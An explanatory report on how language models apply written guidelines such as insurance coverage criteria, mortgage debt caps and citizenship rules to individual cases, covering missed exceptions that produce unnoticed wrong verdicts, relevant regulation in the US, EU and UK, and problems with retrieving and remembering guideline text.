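# Applying written guidelines to individual cases with language models, and the errors that go unnoticed

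## What applying a guideline to a case involves

Hospitals, insurers, banks, courts and government agencies decide many of their cases by comparing a file with a written text. An insurer's reviewer reads a patient's records against the company's coverage criteria, and an immigration official reads an application against a statute. In this report, a *guideline* is any written set of rules or recommendations that an institution applies to individual cases, whatever its legal force. The *verdict* of a rule or a whole guideline is the answer it gives for one case, such as covered, not covered, or undetermined because a fact is missing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of this reading, and some of their errors are very hard to notice.

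Guidelines differ a good deal in tone. NICE (2016), which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, tells doctors not to offer spinal injections for low back pain, but to consider an epidural injection of anaesthetic and steroid for acute and severe sciatica (nerve pain that runs down the leg), where "acute" means lasting less than three months. Fannie Mae, a large American buyer of mortgages, limits the share of monthly income that a borrower's debts may take up in the loans it buys (*B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios*, 2025). The cap is 36% when a person assesses the loan by hand, rising to as much as 45% if the borrower's credit score and reserves are good enough, and 50% when the lender uses Fannie Mae's automated system. Under the main route to citizenship in the *British Nationality Act 1981*, an applicant may have spent at most 450 days abroad in the past five years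 and at most 90 in the past twelve months, and must also be "of good character".

### The parts of a rule

Most guidelines consist of a small number of parts in varying combinations.

| Part | What it does | Real instance |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Brings the rule into play | The 36% cap applies only to loans that a person assesses by hand (Fannie Mae) |
| Requirement | States what must hold | The applicant must know enough English, Welsh or Scottish Gaelic (*British Nationality Act 1981*) |
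| Threshold | Turns a quantity into a yes or a no | At most 450 days abroad in five years (*British Nationality Act 1981*) |
| Exception | Removes a requirement when its own condition holds | The minister may waive the language requirement where age or ill health makes it unreasonable (*British Nationality Act 1981*) |
| Exception to the exception | Brings the requirement back | Certain refinancing loans have no debt cap, except on one qualification path (Fannie Mae) |
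| Override | Settles the verdict whatever the other clauses say | A new second loan on the property always means a fresh assessment, however little the debt ratio moves (Fannie Mae) |
| Cross-reference | Sends the reader to another text | A doctor who suspects cancer or spinal injury must turn to other guidelines (NICE) |

Cross-references matter because they often carry a *dependency*, a link by which one rule's result decides whether or how another rule applies. The nationality statute, for example, has a separate list of requirements for applicants married to a British citizen. For the exceptions to that list, it refers back to the exceptions for everybody else "with the following modifications", which change some references, remove one exception and add a new one. The reader has to make these changes to work out the exceptions for spouses.

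The wording of a guideline also doesn't reliably show which part is which. Fannie Mae's list of exceptions to its debt cap includes several situations in which the cap may be lower, so these "exceptions" tighten the requirement. Punctuation can be just as misleading. *Spinal Pain Management* is a summary of coverage rules from CGS Medicare, a contractor that handles claims for the American public insurer Medicare. Its criterion for epidural injections runs roughly as follows: pain for at least four weeks, and inability to tolerate conservative care (treatment without needles or surgery) or failure to respond to four weeks of it or shingles pain that resists treatment, a four-week wait is not required. Because no brackets group the "and" and the two "or"s, a strict reading could impose the four-week minimum on shingles patients too. Only the last few words rule that out, since they would be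 pointless otherwise. A human reviewer works this out without noticing, but a machine applying the sentence may not work it out at all.

Careful reading alone cannot settle the meaning of some terms. Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the answer in advance (450 days), from standards, which leave it to the judgement of whoever decides the case ("good character", "special circumstances", "medically necessary"). Institutions often turn standards into rules. Capital Blue Cross' *Epidural Steroid Injections for Back Pain* (2026), an American insurer's policy, lists criteria for "medically necessary", including nerve-root pain that has not responded to at least four weeks of conservative management. Such criteria make decisions more uniform, but somebody must still judge what counts as a response. Some guidelines deliberately leave the choice open. Where NICE writes "consider", the doctor and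 the patient choose, so a correct reading can establish only that the option is available.

### The injection rule, worked by hand

An invented rule, simpler than any of these, will serve as the standing example. An insurer covers a spinal injection if the patient has completed six weeks of physiotherapy (A). Inability to tolerate physiotherapy (B) removes that requirement, unless the last assessment of tolerance is more than a year old (C). The insurer always covers a patient with one of a list of named emergency conditions (D). In logical notation the patient is covered when

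A or (B and not C) or D.

A is a requirement with a threshold, B an exception, C an exception to the exception, and D an override. The resemblance to the Medicare criterion is deliberate.

Suppose a doctor requests an injection for a patient, Maria, on 1 September 2026. The reviewer first has to *find the rules*: the version of the policy in force on that date and the list of emergency conditions, which may well be in a separate appendix. Relying on a summary is risky here. For example, the British government's own *Form AN guidance* (2025) for citizenship applicants states that it is not a complete statement of the law.

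Next the reviewer must *establish the facts*. In a note of 14 April 2026 in Maria's file, a physiotherapist wrote that she stopped the exercises after two weeks because they made the pain worse, and judged her unable to continue. Nothing in the file points to a condition on the emergency list. So A is false, B is true, C is false (the assessment is under five months old) and D is false.

The third step is to *apply each rule*. Maria fails the physiotherapy requirement. The exception for intolerance applies to her, and the clause about old assessments does not cancel it. The emergency override does not apply. The reviewer then *combines the results* by putting these values into the formula. This gives "false or (true and not false) or false", which is true, so Maria is covered.

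Last, the reviewer must *give reasons*. Good reasons name the clause that decided the case and the document that supports each fact. Here, the verdict is "covered" because the assessment of 14 April 2026 is less than a year old and records that the patient cannot tolerate physiotherapy. If the physiotherapist had written that assessment in April 2025 and every other fact were the same, C would be true and the correct verdict would be "not covered".

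### From logic program to language model

Computer scientists had automated the applying and combining of rules by the 1980s. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes a translation of about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a list of statements of the form "A if B and C". Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months of 1983 without legal help. By the end of that year, about 150 rules, out of an estimated 500 for the complete Act, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The program worked backwards from the question to the conditions, asked the user for facts, and could show the rules it had used to reach each conclusion.

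The Act contains the same nesting as the injection rule. Section 11 makes certain people citizens, then provides that a person to whom P applies shall not become one "unless" Q. Sergot and colleagues wrote this as a general rule with one extra condition, that section 11(2) does not prevent the person from acquiring citizenship. They defined "prevent" as P and not Q, and the program treated "not Q" as true whenever every attempt to show Q failed. This usually works for exceptions, because it is natural to assume that a person doesn't fall under one if nobody can show that she does.

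It does not always work. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. Sergot and colleagues pointed out that if the program handles both "not"s in this provision in its usual way, an infant whose parents are unknown does not get citizenship. That is the opposite of what the Act is meant to do, even though every step of the computation would be valid. They avoided the problem by having the program prompt the user for answers to certain questions.

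Sergot and colleagues mostly left standards undefined. The program could assume that a vague condition held and give a qualified answer: Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character. *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* (2022), an assessment by the law and computing research project COHUBICOL, objects that only courts and tribunals can settle what such terms mean, that a user's reading may differ from theirs, and that the program contained no case law. Sergot and colleagues had already acknowledged the lack of case law, and claimed only to apply rules mechanically, not to simulate legal reasoning. The program also took work to maintain. A late section under which children could become legitimate when their parents married required them to change every rule that mentioned a parent.

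With language models, rules can again be read as prose. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Further training makes it follow instructions, so someone can give it a policy and a file, ask a question and get an answer in ordinary sentences. It can handle every step of Maria's case, separately or in a single reply: searching for the relevant clauses, pulling dates and diagnoses out of the notes, judging each condition, combining the results and drafting the letter. Nobody has to translate the guideline into formal notation first, and a phrase like "unable to tolerate" presents no special difficulty. The drawback is that the verdict no longer follows by necessity from a fixed set of statements that people can inspect. Some designers therefore use the model only for reading and leave the deduction to a logic engine, a program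 that computes the verdict from rules already in formal notation.

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Austria's Erste Bank that uses a model at nearly every step. The model first went through the 90 paragraphs of the bank's corporate lending principles and turned the usable ones into 36 structured records, with separate fields for the condition that triggers the rule, its exceptions and its references to other documents. It then checked each loan application against each record and returned a verdict with a justification. The possible verdicts were that the application was compliant, that it was non-compliant, that information was missing, or that a person should review it.

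Voboril tested the prototype on 11 real applications with 13 known "policy exceptions", this bank's term for departures from policy that staff must flag. The model flagged 11 of the 13 exceptions. It identified another but marked the rule as compliant because the application already mentioned the departure. In the last case, it did not flag that covenants (conditions which bind the borrower) were missing, because the file listed covenants from an earlier loan and the model could not determine which loan they belonged to. The prototype more often flagged too much, which takes up staff time but at least means somebody sees the case.

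### Silent misapplication

Suppose a model denies Maria's request on the grounds that the policy requires six weeks of physiotherapy and the patient completed two. Both facts are correct, but the verdict is wrong because the model missed the exception. A reviewer could discover this only by checking the policy and the file. This is a *silent misapplication*, a wrong verdict in the usual form with a plausible reason, so that nothing in the output reveals the error.

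An error in Maria's case would be a *wrongful denial*, a refusal of what the guideline grants. With the physiotherapist's note from 2025, the likely error is a *wrongful approval*, in which the model sees that the patient cannot tolerate physiotherapy but overlooks the age of the assessment. Both kinds of error occurred in *ContextAdapt* (2026), a test of how models adjust to different settings, which included cases with a documented professional exception to a default rule. Models kept to the default in 3.5% of the relevant responses although the exception applied, and invoked an exception without grounds in 1.3%.

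Other failures of language models get more attention, partly because they are easier to catch. If a model cites an invented clause, anyone who looks it up will find that it doesn't exist, whereas the physiotherapy clause in Maria's letter is real. When a model refuses to answer or the software crashes, staff get no verdict and know they must handle the case themselves.

An expert's decision to depart from a guideline is different from a misreading of it. A doctor may understand what the guideline recommends, decide that it does not suit a particular patient, and write down her reasons.

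A guideline can also be wrong. *Commonly used interventional procedures for non-cancer chronic spine pain*, a guideline published in the medical journal *The BMJ*, advises against such injections, according to Pain News Network's *New Guideline Recommends Against Injections for Chronic Back Pain*. The Medicare criteria set a minimum duration of pain and no maximum, so they may well cover some of the same patients. A reviewer who approves an injection that meets those criteria has applied them correctly, even if the BMJ panel is right about the medicine. Reading a guideline more carefully does not correct an error in the guideline itself. The panel noted that further research may alter its own recommendations.

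An error is "silent" when the output doesn't reveal it, though someone who knows the case may still spot it. Since January 2026, technology companies in a Medicare pilot called WISeR have reviewed requests for epidural injections and other procedures in six American states, under the existing coverage rules. According to the *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, clinicians at these companies review the requests that are heading for refusal. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) describes an Oklahoma radiologist who received a denial that cited numbness, although he had recorded four times that his patient had none. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in the neck and received a refusal about the mid-back.

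Doctors suspect that the software misread these files, but nobody has established whether a model or a person did. The chief executive of the company that handles Oklahoma said he had not heard of any such errors by its AI. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS itself wrote to the contractor for Washington State about "denial patterns that raise questions", though the released letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. In both anecdotes, the people in a position to notice the errors were the doctors who had written the notes.

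### What high assurance demands

A *high-assurance domain* is a field in which people may use a system only with documented grounds for believing that serious errors are rare enough. Good average accuracy does not supply those grounds, and the injection rule shows why. Its four yes-or-no facts give sixteen possible cases. A model that forgets the exception, and in effect applies "A or D", gets fifteen of them right, as does a model that remembers the exception but forgets its time limit. In a real caseload, the score could be even higher. If one patient in fifty is in Maria's position, the first model is right 98% of the time but wrong about every patient like her.

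In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". They have a stake in the result, since their company, Aethis, builds a rule engine that competes with the models. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct verdict in 61 of 68 scenarios (about 90%) under an invented statute on spacecraft certification. All seven errors were wrongful denials. They ran each of the seven failed scenarios ten more times, and the model was wrong in all 70 trials, which they described as "consistent, confident, and wrong". Asking again or taking a majority vote over several answers would not have corrected these errors.

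A month later most of those failures had disappeared, and the error rate on the same scenarios was down to 1.5%, under the same model name and with no announced change of version. The improvement was good for users but is awkward for an institution that has to vouch for its decisions, because the March test no longer described the system in use by April, and a model that can improve without notice can presumably also get worse. Newer models will score differently again. Even a perfect test score doesn't show that a model is always right. Simpson and colleagues also report 43 correct verdicts out of 43 on a simpler set of rules, and calculate that this result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 92%.

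So an institution in such a field needs to know how often the system is right and which patients or applicants its errors affect. It also needs to know whether those errors are denials or approvals, how much harm each does, and how high the error rate could be given the number of cases tested. It must be able to check that the system now running is the one that was tested, and to trace a verdict back to the clauses and facts behind it. Safety engineers call a structured argument built from such evidence an assurance case.

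## Choosing which decisions a model may take part in

How much evidence an institution needs depends on what it lets the model do. A model *drafts* when it summarises the file or writes the letter while a person works out the verdict. It *screens* when it flags some cases for attention, as the Erste Bank prototype did. It *recommends* when it proposes a verdict that a person accepts or rejects, and it *decides* when its verdict takes effect without anyone looking at the case.

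One model can have different roles under different rules of the same guideline, or for different verdicts under the same rule. For example, an insurer might let it approve requests by itself but have a clinician review every request it would deny. A model's role can also drift over time. If a reviewer has a few minutes per case and accepts nearly everything the model proposes, the model is making the decisions in practice, whatever its official role.

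### Four questions for each rule

Before building anything, an institution can sort its rules by asking the following about each of them.

1. Are the facts in the file? If a rule depends on something outside the file, the model can at most say what is missing.
2. Does the rule need judgement? If so, the model can collect the relevant passages, but a person should make the judgement. A judgement that somebody has already made and written down counts as a fact. Maria's physiotherapist has judged that she cannot tolerate the exercises, so a reviewer only has to find that note and its date.
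3. Which direction of error does harm? If wrongful denials do far more damage than wrongful approvals, the model may approve clear cases and pass the rest to a person. If wrongful approvals are worse, a person should check the approvals. If both are serious, the model should recommend at most.
4. Can anyone undo the harm? Somebody has to notice an error before anyone can correct it. People who receive a refusal have a motive to object, though the letter may not mention the exception they needed. Hardly anyone complains about a wrongful approval.

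The most restrictive answer sets the model's role for that rule.

In the Erste Bank prototype, Voboril had the model keep a paragraph of the lending principles only if it set a requirement for the content of a loan application and at least one sample application contained the relevant information. This removed rules about who may approve a loan, which nobody can check from the application alone. The model still returned "missing information" for 25 of the 396 checks, mainly because the rules referred to documents it could not open.

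### An injection, a mortgage and a passport

The table applies the questions to the injection rule, Fannie Mae's debt cap for manually assessed loans, and the main route to British citizenship.

| | Spinal injection | Mortgage | Citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the file? | Usually | Yes, if the income and debt records are complete | Partly, since the applicant supplies the travel dates |
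| Judgement needed? | Little, except for signs of an emergency | Some, over which income counts | Yes, for "good character" and waivers |
| Harmful direction | Mostly denial | Both | Both |
| Can anyone undo it? | The cost, but not weeks of pain | Often too late once the sale falls through or the lender pays out | A refused applicant can reapply; the state can rarely take citizenship back |
| Model's role | Approves clear cases, refers the rest | Recommends | Screens and drafts |

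The form of the injection rule is one reason to treat approvals and denials differently. Its routes to coverage are joined by "or", so a model that finds six weeks of completed physiotherapy in the record can approve the request without examining anything else. To deny a request correctly, the model must be right that the physiotherapy is incomplete, that the exception for intolerance fails or has lapsed, and that the patient has none of the emergency conditions. It could misapply the rule in any of these findings without anyone noticing. A wrongful approval makes the insurer pay for an injection and exposes the patient to the risks of a procedure that her own doctor requested, whereas a wrongful denial can leave her in pain, or permanently injured if she has an emergency condition.

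Suppose a mortgage applicant earns $6,000 a month and owes $2,300 a month on all debts, a ratio of about 38%. This exceeds the basic cap of 36% but is under the 45% that Fannie Mae allows with a good enough credit score and reserves. A model that applies only the basic cap would refuse the loan even if the applicant meets the conditions for the higher one, while a model that applies the higher cap without checking those conditions may approve a loan the applicant cannot afford. A calculator can do the division. The model is more useful for finding the figures and the conditions for the higher cap, which the person assessing the loan can then check.

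The *British Nationality Act 1981* limits the time an applicant for citizenship can spend abroad to 450 days, but lets the minister disregard the excess in the special circumstances of a particular case. An applicant who has spent 460 days abroad may therefore still qualify, even though the requirements are joined by "and" and a single failure looks like enough for a refusal. A model that refuses everyone over the limit ignores this exception. A model can usefully count the days, point out gaps in the travel history and flag that a waiver is possible, but the official has to decide whether to grant one.

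### Medical coverage and clinical software

American law treats denials differently from approvals. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans as an alternative to the government's own Medicare coverage. The July 2026 text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, requires these plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. They may write their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and must publish any they write. According to the text in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, if a plan expects to fully or partly refuse care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other qualified professional must review the decision before the plan issues it. Full approvals don't require this review.

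CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) applies these rules to software. A plan may use an algorithm to assist with coverage decisions, but the plan remains responsible for the result. An algorithm that determines coverage from a larger data set instead of the individual patient's records does not comply, and plans may not deny a hospital admission on the basis of AI alone. Plans also cannot use AI to shift their published criteria over time. An unannounced update that changes how a model applies an exception arguably shifts the criteria, even if their wording stays the same.

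The Biden administration had proposed a further rule against discrimination by plans that use AI for prior authorisation (the insurer's approval before treatment), but CMS left it out of the final rule in April 2025 (Patil and Graham, *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*, 2025). Traditional Medicare, where the WISeR pilot runs, has separate arrangements.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter. According to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, only a licensed physician or other health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. AI tools may not deny, delay or modify care based even partly on medical necessity, though insurers may use tools that meet the law's conditions elsewhere in the review. The ban on delay could apply even to screening, if a model's flag moves a request into a slower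 queue. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) describes other states' moves to regulate AI in coverage decisions.

Different rules apply when a doctor uses software to choose a treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes one of them. The software must be meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of the four conditions on 6 January 2026, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental.

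When a language model applies a clinical guideline, independent review would presumably require the software to show the clause and the passages it used from the patient's notes. A fluent summary of the reasons would not let the doctor discover a missing exception. The same act separately exempts software that determines eligibility for health benefits, so the FDA normally has no authority over an insurer's coverage checker.

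### Credit

American banking regulators replaced their main guidance on the risks of models in April 2026. A footnote in the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative AI, so the guidance does not apply to a language model that checks lending rules. The guidance also excludes rule-based software that always gives the same output for the same input and has no statistical theory behind it, which would cover most logic engines. A bank could therefore build a policy checker from a language model and a logic engine, and the guidance would apply to neither.

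The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for the tools it excludes. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced a plan to ask for information on banks' use of generative AI in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). Some of the guidance would still be sensible for a language model, such as having independent experts challenge the system and giving them enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

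Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failed score, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If one negative factor triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name it.

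This duty offers limited protection against silent misapplication. Suppose the lender refuses the borrower with a 38% ratio because a model overlooked the higher cap. The lender can accurately give "debt ratio" as the factor it considered. The commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the letter can comply without mentioning that a higher cap exists. When a language model supplies the reason, accuracy is also harder to judge, because the reason is generated text and may not match what produced the verdict.

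When facts are missing, the lender may send the applicant a notice that the application is incomplete. But if the file already contains enough to decide, the lender cannot lawfully give incompleteness as the reason for a refusal. A model that abstains too readily could therefore lead a lender to give an unlawful reason.

Two CFPB circulars explained how the duty applied to complex models and to the standard checklist of reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, but the regulation and the commentary remain. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that since 21 July 2026 the regulation has no longer recognised disparate impact, the principle that a neutral practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. This change may make some errors harder to challenge, such as a misread exception that mostly hurts one group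 of applicants.

### European law

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, deciding on public benefits, examining visa and asylum applications, and helping judges apply the law to the facts. Systems for these uses will need risk management, logs and effective human oversight. Erste Bank's checker deals with loans to companies, so it probably falls outside the credit entry, which covers natural persons.

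These obligations do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Whether they apply to a system will depend on its role, because the Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task without materially influencing the decision, unless they profile people.

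Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law that has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

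In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much harder for an institution to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the machine proposes. A lender had refused a woman credit, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score was a probability of repayment, but the court's reasoning also seems to fit a language model whose recommendations staff almost always follow. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in a package separate from the AI amendments.

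Neither text applies to British citizenship decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's own version of Article 22. It permits more automated decisions but keeps a right to human intervention.

### Lawyers

A lawyer who uses a model to apply a statute to a client's case keeps all her ordinary duties. The American Bar Association, whose model rules of conduct most states have adopted in some form, explained how these duties apply to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. She must understand the tool well enough to use it competently, protect the client's confidences, supervise the people who use it and make no false statements to a court. How closely she has to check the output depends on the tool and the task, but she cannot let the tool replace her professional judgement.

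Courts have mostly enforced these duties against lawyers who cited invented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief with fictitious decisions from ChatGPT and then stood by them. A lawyer can catch that error by looking up the citations, but has to read the statute itself to find an exception the model overlooked.

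### When a proxy replaces the test

Sorting the rules does not help if the system then tests for something other than the fact a rule depends on. Institutions often have a figure that is easier to obtain, and they may use it instead. For example, insurers use software to predict how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. But under the rule, coverage depends on whether this patient still needs that level of care, which the prediction does not establish even if it is accurate on average. CMS wrote in its memo that a plan may not end coverage on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition.

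Australia's Robodebt scheme made this kind of substitution on a national scale between 2015 and 2019, with no language model involved. Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The welfare department compared annual income figures from the tax office with what recipients had reported. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy with payslips or similar evidence, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefits, and the department demanded repayment of the difference.

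A man might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose his job and claim benefits for the other half. He earned nothing while claiming, so he was entitled to the full payment. Averaging spreads his 26,000 dollars over 26 fortnights, which gives him an income of 1,000 dollars in each and makes his benefits look like an overpayment. The method is reliable only for people with a steady income. It can go wrong even for someone who claims all year, because benefits start to fall only above a certain income and stop entirely at a higher one, so the benefit calculated from an average income can differ from the average of the benefits due each fortnight.

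Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid, with the government's consent. When approving a class action settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars against about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

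The software divided by 26 correctly every time. A test that compared its output with its specification would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in the specification. Comparing tax records with reported income was reasonable, since a discrepancy is a good reason to ask a question. The misapplication began when the average was treated as the answer to that question. An insurer would make the same mistake with the injection rule if it told a model to count physiotherapy invoices, or to approve requests that resemble last year's approvals.

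### Discretion and accountability

One reason to give models a larger role is the amount of text that staff have to know. Erste Bank's lending policy has 90 paragraphs and seven annexes, and refers to 38 other documents. Voboril notes that account managers sometimes overlook requirements because so much depends on what each of them knows. The prototype found departures from policy that nobody had marked, including missing collateral. In another file, it found that the company was too small to need a full environmental and social questionnaire, and that the shorter form required of smaller companies was missing. Busy people tend to skip conditional rules like these. However, Voboril had an expert examine only selected findings, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

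A model can also apply every rule to every file, at a volume that no department could staff, and treat similar applicants alike. Consistency is a weaker advantage than it sounds, because a model that misreads an exception may do so for every applicant who needs it, whereas different human reviewers tend to make different mistakes. Robodebt was perfectly consistent and still produced wrong decisions. A model's benefit is most secure when people still review in full the files it screens, because it can then catch problems they miss. If the bank drops the full review to save time, nobody will catch what the model misses. Voboril concludes that the prototype cannot replace a full manual review.

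Defenders of human decisions argue that an official can recognise a case the drafters never imagined and depart from the rule. Critics reply that the same freedom allows favouritism and prejudice. Checking whether the guideline grants discretion resolves part of this dispute. If it does, as with the waiver for days abroad, applying the rule correctly includes considering that discretion, and a system that never does so misapplies the rule. An official who waives a requirement out of sympathy also misapplies the rule if the guideline grants no discretion.

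Automation also tends to make discretion less visible. For example, someone has to decide whether ten sessions spread over six weeks count as six weeks of physiotherapy. A reviewer decides this for one patient, who can appeal, but the person who writes the model's instructions decides it for all patients at once and may not notice that she has made policy. An institution can keep such choices open to challenge by recording them and who made them.

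The remaining argument for a human decision is that someone must answer for it. A person's signature achieves little if they lack the time to read the file or the standing to disagree with the software. In 2026 California's legislature passed AB 2575, which dealt with protection for clinicians who override decision support software and with responsibility when they do not. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September (Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, 2026). Clinicians in the state therefore still make the final judgement, but without the bill's protection when they override the software.

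## Getting the right rules in front of the model

Once an institution chooses which rules a model may apply, it has to supply them. A model without the exception for patients who cannot tolerate physiotherapy will refuse Maria's injection however well it reasons. The institution can rely on what the model learned in training, have software look up relevant passages for each case, give the model the whole text, or turn the text into a list of rules in advance.

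### What models remember

Relying on a model's memory of the guidelines takes no preparation, and training data includes a great deal of published guidance. This is an option only for public texts, because a bank's or insurer's internal policy is unlikely to be in that data.

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models recall medical guidelines. Its test, CPGBench, covers 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it to a patient. Eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 then had to identify the recommendation in each conversation and the guideline it came from. They recognised 71% to 90% of the recommendations but named the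 right guideline for only 4% to 30%.

The second task measured whether the models followed the recommendations. Tan and colleagues ended each conversation at the patient's last message before the clinician's advice, and the tested model wrote the next reply. It received no guideline and no hint that one was relevant. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the reply contained the one recommendation the conversation was based on. By this measure, the models followed between 22% (Llama 3 8B) and 63% (GPT-5) of the recommendations.

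A reply that gives other sound advice, or asks a sensible question first, counts as a failure here, so a failure is not necessarily bad medicine. The judge was also too generous in at least one case, crediting a reply with recommending tebentafusp, a specific drug for an eye cancer, when it had mentioned only immunotherapy in general. Recognising advice that is already on the page is easier than producing it, but the gap between the two tasks was even wider for the 6,632 highest-risk recommendations, where an error could cause severe harm within hours or days. GPT-5 recognised 87% of these and followed 61%.

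Newer models score higher, though on a different test. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) had seven of Google's Gemini models write plans for 3,200 invented patients, based on the doctors' reference work *BMJ Best Practice*. When the models worked from memory alone, 72% of the weakest model's plans were acceptable, compared with 83% for the strongest, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fewer than 1% contained a major error such as a contraindicated treatment. Letting the models search the web raised the share of acceptable plans by only 0.8 percentage points on average. These figures don't show directly how much models have improved since CPGBench, because the grader accepted equivalent treatments, and Gemini models also wrote the cases and graded the plans.

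A model's memory of guidelines also goes out of date. In 2024 a European urology guideline recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for bladder cancer. The 2025 edition dropped the recommendation after the drug's American approval for this use was withdrawn, according to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026). A model that learned from the earlier edition may keep recommending the drug. An institution also can't trace a verdict to a clause if the model names the right source less than a third of the time.

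### Passages that arrive alone

In *retrieval*, software splits the guideline into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with each question, then gives the model the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This works for collections too large for a model to read at once, and a reviewer can see which passages the model received.

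A search can return a passage without its exception, definitions or annex. Suppose the insurer's policy has the six-week requirement on page 3, the intolerance exception on page 9 under "Special circumstances", and the list of emergency conditions in an appendix. A search for "spinal injection after physiotherapy" will probably find page 3. The appendix lists diseases and may never mention injections or physiotherapy, so the search may well miss it. The model then has no sign that part of the rule is missing.

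*Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) compares several ways of splitting the German civil code into passages for search and finds that whole sections or subsections work best. Fixed-length passages routinely separate a condition from its consequence. Even a whole section leaves out any text it refers to elsewhere, and the exception to a rule is sometimes in a different provision.

*CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) builds a test from cross-references of this kind in Danish and Polish legal texts. Under one Danish passage, costs incurred by the police are reimbursed "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". Someone asks whose costs are reimbursed if an officer fails to complete training through his own fault. The passage contains the answer, but only paragraph 4(1) mentions training or fault, so a search by meaning is unlikely to match the passage to the question.

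A language model had added a note on its context to every passage, but the search still put the right passage among the first ten results for only 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. These rates are not typical, because Jalocha and Michelsen deliberately kept questions that an ordinary search fails on, and about a fifth of the questions they checked by hand were flawed. Often the search ranked the paragraph that was referred to higher than the passage with the answer.

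The software could fix this by following each cross-reference and attaching the text it points to, an approach that *Chunking German Legal Code* leaves to future work. An institution with a few dozen guidelines could also link each rule to its exceptions, definitions and annexes by hand, so that the model always receives them together.

Finding the right document can be a problem too. Bergamaschi and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash choose up to five titles from 354. Its choices included the right one in 97% of cases about treatment, where the patient's condition is usually known, and in 56% of cases about diagnosis, where the symptoms fit many conditions. An insurer's reviewer is in a position closer to the treatment cases, since the request names the procedure.

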